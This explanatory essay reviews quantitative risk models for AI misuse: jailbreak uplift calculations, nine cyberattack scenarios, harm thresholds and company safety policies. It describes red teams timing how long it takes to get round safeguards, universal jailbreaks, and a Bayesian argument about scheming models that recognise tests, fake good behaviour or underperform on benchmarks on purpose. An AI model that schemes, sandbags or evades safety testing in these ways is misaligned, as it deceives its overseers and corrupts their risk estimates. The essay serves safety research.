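The numbers in this example are invented. People make 100 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Ninety of the attempts last one month and ten last ten months. With the unprotected assistant, the chance of success after t months is t²/5,000, which is 0.02% after one month and 2% after ten. Without the assistant, the chance is a tenth of that. The safeguards double the time the work takes.

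With the unprotected assistant, the expected number of successes per year is 90 × 0.0002 + 10 × 0.02, or 0.218, so the expected damage is $218 million. Without the assistant, it is $22 million. Because the chance of success grows with the square of the time, safeguards that double the time divide the expected damage by four, to $55 million. The uplift is therefore $196 million a year without safeguards and $33 million with them.

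Halving or doubling one input at a time changes the $33 million as follows:

| Input | Uplift if halved ($ million) | Uplift if doubled ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 16 | 65 |
| Damage per success | 16 | 65 |
| Chance of success without the assistant | 44 | 11 |
| Months spent on the ten long attempts | 10 | 123 |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | 5 | 87 |
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | 75 | 2 |

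The months spent on the ten long attempts change the uplift most in dollars, from $10 million to $123 million, or about 12 times. The time needed to get round the safeguards matters more in proportion, because halving it gives an uplift over 30 times as large as doubling it. A red team might measure that time to within a factor of two. But specialists have to estimate how long people would keep trying, and they could be wrong by a factor of 100 about how many people would try or how much damage they would do, which would make the uplift wrong by the same factor.

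The example also shows two weaknesses in the model. If getting round the safeguards took three times as long, the formula would give a negative uplift, as if the assistant made the world safer. This happens because the model assumes novices keep trying to get round the safeguards, when they could give up on the assistant and work without it. The model also assumes the same number of attempts whether or not the assistant exists. If its release led 50% more people to try, the uplift would rise from $33 million to $60 million.

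Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think analysts can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk.

### Safeguards that fail after release

A red team may miss a weakness that thousands of users find later. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a simple method that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. In the example, the uplift would then rise from $33 million a year towards $196 million.

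The risk would climb only after a delay, because people need time to make use of the new method. Clymer and colleagues simulate this delay by starting attempts at random dates and removing the safeguards partway through. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A developer who has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The argument does not work for harms that a user could cause within days. Clymer and colleagues leave those for future work.

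Clymer and colleagues support some claims in their finished safety case with concrete evidence. For instance, they argue that the red team is a fair stand-in for novices because the developer hires skilled people, pays them well for breaking the safeguards, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. But they list only "expert assessment" as evidence that the uplift model and its inputs are conservative. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and still consider it generally more helpful than no model.

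### Nine kinds of cyberattack

AI may also attract more attackers or let each of them attack more often. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, allow for this by letting AI change every factor in the calculation:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The same group applied the method to nine scenarios in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from an amateur tricking a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account to a state stealing secrets. Three others are data theft with bought passwords, the theft of login details for resale, and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. The remaining four are ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim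 pays) on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage without AI, using incident records and reports from police and security companies. They then divide the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Modest disagreements about the steps can therefore produce a large disagreement about the whole attack. If ten steps each succeed 60% of the time, the attack succeeds about once in 165 attempts, compared with once in 35 if each step succeeds 70% of the time.

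Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, connect these steps to what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, with 40 puzzles like those in hacking contests, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each benchmark. For every factor in the model, they ask experts to estimate its value if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks as hard as a chosen task but no harder. Once the experts have answered for all five difficulty levels, anyone can turn a new system's benchmark score into a risk estimate without consulting them again.

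The experts follow the IDEA protocol. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss the answers as a group and revise their own in private.

Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, the computer draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual damage. All the values in a round come from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to help attackers in one way may well expect it to help in others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attackers and their chance of success, and another thinks it will multiply the number by ten and the chance by five. The two then expect 4 and 50 times as much damage, or 27 times on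 average. Averaging each factor before multiplying would give 6 × 3.5, or only 21 times.

### How wide the estimates were

Only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, used human experts to estimate the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of ability, give ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, role-played five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

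In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all in the one about amateur invoice fraud. Systems that could solve every task on both benchmarks would increase it much further.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, and a few very high estimates largely determined it.

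In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies three quantities, so if each is 70% too low, the product is about 1/37 of the correct value. In the full calculation, the increase in damage that the human experts expected could be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. Eight of the nine results rely on the simulated experts, so those eight may be systematically too low.

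In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the estimates implied that current AI reduced the damage. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think the shape of its uncertainty ranges also contributed. Where the estimates without AI had a long tail on one side, the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, which can change the average even if the best guess stays the same. The method sets the average at (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the best guess and b the highest value. If the best guess is 10, narrowing the range from 5–100 to 5–15 lowers the average from about 24 to 10, which would cut the estimated damage by more than half.

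Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the figures can help to compare risks and set priorities.

### A measured input

A randomised trial in biology, reported in 2026, provides a rare measurement of uplift. It tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices in a laboratory, and found no significant difference on its main outcome. The estimated effect on success at a single task ranged from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made the novices less successful, to 2.62 times.

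A finding of no significant difference does not show that there is no effect. In the illustrative calculation, the unprotected assistant made success ten times as likely. If the work consisted of four tasks in a row, and AI had the same effect on each, it would need to make each task only 1.8 times as likely to succeed to produce that tenfold increase. Over four tasks, the trial's range runs from 0.3 to 47 times, so a tenfold increase is well inside it. Real effects would vary between tasks, and no chance of success can exceed 100%, but the trial's results are clearly compatible with both a harmless assistant and a dangerous one.

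Still, the trial's range would shrink predictably with more participants. With four times as many people and the same central estimate, it would be about 1.0 to 1.9. By contrast, a range elicited from an expert describes only what the expert believes, and asking more experts would not necessarily bring the answer closer to the truth.

Murray and colleagues prefer controlled trials where possible. But trials are expensive, they measure only existing systems, and researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers for them. The biology trial, for example, does not cover the more capable models that developers have released since mid-2025.

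### Common thresholds from expected harm

AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, which outsiders cannot easily compare. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues proposed translating these thresholds into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm without AI. They multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers and lower if only vetted customers can. It can be higher if anyone can download the model.

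The analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By its calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. The analysis compares this increase with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, a California AI safety law. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

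Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success probabilities and exposure factors themselves, and describe them as illustrative. They show that their conclusion about public access still holds when some assumptions change a lot. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is still about $14 billion. If AI helps defenders enough to cancel out the whole increase in attacks by less skilled criminals, about $18 billion of added harm remains.

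Such a result would be very difficult to check against the record. A billion dollars is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, and the range around that estimate is $900 billion wide, so no plausible statistics could show whether a particular model had added a billion. The comparison is also inexact because, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, the California figure is for a single incident, while theirs is the total for a year of mostly small crimes.

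Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards does not depend on the dollar figures. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Earlier models never finished it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A model would trigger the safeguards if the lower confidence limit on its completion rate were above zero. Anterola and colleagues intend this rule to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but by the statistical method they name, the lower limit is above zero whenever a model has finished even once. A model that finishes a tenth of the time also has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts and not triggering the safeguards.

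For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any numerical estimate. They divide an attack into six stages. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the laboratory knowledge. The later stages depend more on physical obstacles and practical skill, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with them. The chance of completing the whole attack cannot exceed the chance of completing the hardest stage, so a large gain in knowledge may still leave the overall chance small. Until someone measures the later stages, a developer can only hope that it does.

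### Prior odds and scheming

Some of the worst outcomes could happen without a malicious user. An AI system might be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. According to a Bayesian argument from an online forum, developers who say they have ruled this out are not justified in their confidence, because the probability of scheming remains too high under plausible prior probabilities and strengths of evidence.

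The calculation needs only two inputs, and the values here are illustrative. A developer starts with a 10% probability that a new model is scheming. The model then passes tests that an honest model would always pass and a scheming model would pass half the time. The probability of scheming falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or 5.3%. To bring the probability below 1 in 1,000, the tests would have to catch more than 99% of scheming models.

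Seven such sets of tests would be enough if their results were independent, since a scheming model would have a 1 in 128 chance of passing all seven. But a model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise others. If half of all scheming models can recognise every test, at least half will pass however many tests the developer adds, and the probability of scheming never falls below 5.3%.

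Nobody knows the right prior, so 5.3% should not be treated as the real probability of scheming. A developer who starts at 1 in 1,000 has almost reached the target before running any tests. But the developer's confidence then comes from the prior, and the developer has to explain why 1 in 1,000 is a better starting point than 1 in 10. As with Butler and Finelli's argument, the critic only has to show that reasonable inputs leave too much doubt.

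A safety case can sometimes avoid having to rule out scheming. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model with hidden goals is unlikely to have goals that would make it help novices cause large-scale harm. If they are right, their case can tolerate some chance of scheming, though it still depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. They also wrote in 2025 that current models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Developers would need to reassess this for each more capable model.

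Scheming could also corrupt the other estimates. If a model deliberately does badly on benchmarks, every risk model that uses its scores will underestimate the danger. Murray and colleagues expect that if they explicitly estimated this possibility, together with the chance that testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the resulting uncertainty would outweigh every other uncertainty in their calculations.

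### Calibration, missing attacks and moving targets

An expert is well calibrated if the truth falls within their 90% ranges about 90% of the time. Nobody can check this for catastrophic harm, because there are almost no outcomes to compare with the estimates. Murray and colleagues ran a weaker check of whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the latter. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

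In a separate check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model of attacks without AI before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about estimates for conventional attacks, which the reviewer knew from experience, but nobody has similar experience of attackers using AI systems that do not exist yet.

The choice of scenarios introduces another error that the experts' ranges don't include. Murray and colleagues chose from 560 possible combinations of types of attacker, target and method, and favoured those with a history. They argue that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but a claim about catastrophe may depend mainly on attacks without precedent, just as the risk in the earlier reactor example came mainly from the flood.

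Unlike pumps and valves, attackers and defenders also respond to each other. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal its victims' data and lock their files, but now often only steals the data. A model that treats locking the files as a necessary step would be out of date. The nine cyber models also overstate the risk by assuming that attackers have full use of the AI system and that defenders do not adapt, but understate it by leaving out new attacks. As with the Reactor Safety Study, nobody can say which errors are larger.

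These problems make a figure like $67.9 billion look far more precise than it is. Murray and colleagues answer that vague words are worse. If one expert says AI will "significantly" increase ransomware and another disagrees, they may not know what they disagree about. With numbers, they can see whether they differ over the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage. A number can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, the modelers know they have to revise it.

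One of their cyber models predicts that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per ransomware group that both steal data and lock files will rise enough for security companies to notice. Outsiders could check this, but the condition had not been met by July 2026, when Anterola and colleagues reported that AI systems had solved about 93% of Cybench but only a small share of BountyBench. By the time it is met, AI systems and cybercrime will both have changed, so it will be hard to tell what caused any increase.

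The reply is therefore strongest for common crimes, where errors will eventually show up in the statistics. For a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, it justifies publishing the numbers so that others can criticise them, but it provides no feedback to correct them. Pessimistic inputs do not fully solve the problem either. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

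### What developers and regulators ask for

Company policies still rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues cite METR, which found such thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies. Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to a risk model, since its threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it describes the scale in words, not numbers. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 therefore triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's policy, while Mythos Preview, which did better on the simulated network attack, triggered none under Anthropic's.

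When companies have had little evidence about a risk, they have often taken precautions because they could not rule it out. OpenAI applied its "High" biological threshold to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Anthropic similarly applied its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and later wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed it. Each company had only to acknowledge that the evidence did not support a claim of safety, which did not require estimating a probability.

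SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to deal with catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions specify how severe the harm must be, but they don't set a tolerable frequency for it, as aviation does with its limit of one failure in a billion hours. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, not for exceeding a limit that applies to all companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasises risk modelling, which is one reason Murray and colleagues give for developing their method.

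According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started to include safety cases in their research and policies. In September 2026, OpenAI put forward a proposal on safety cases for training. A developer could not reuse the uplift model for such a case without changes, because the uplift model's best-measured input comes from a red team attacking a finished assistant. A safety case written before training would have to predict the abilities of an AI model that does not exist yet, so it would depend even more on extrapolated benchmark scores and expert estimates.
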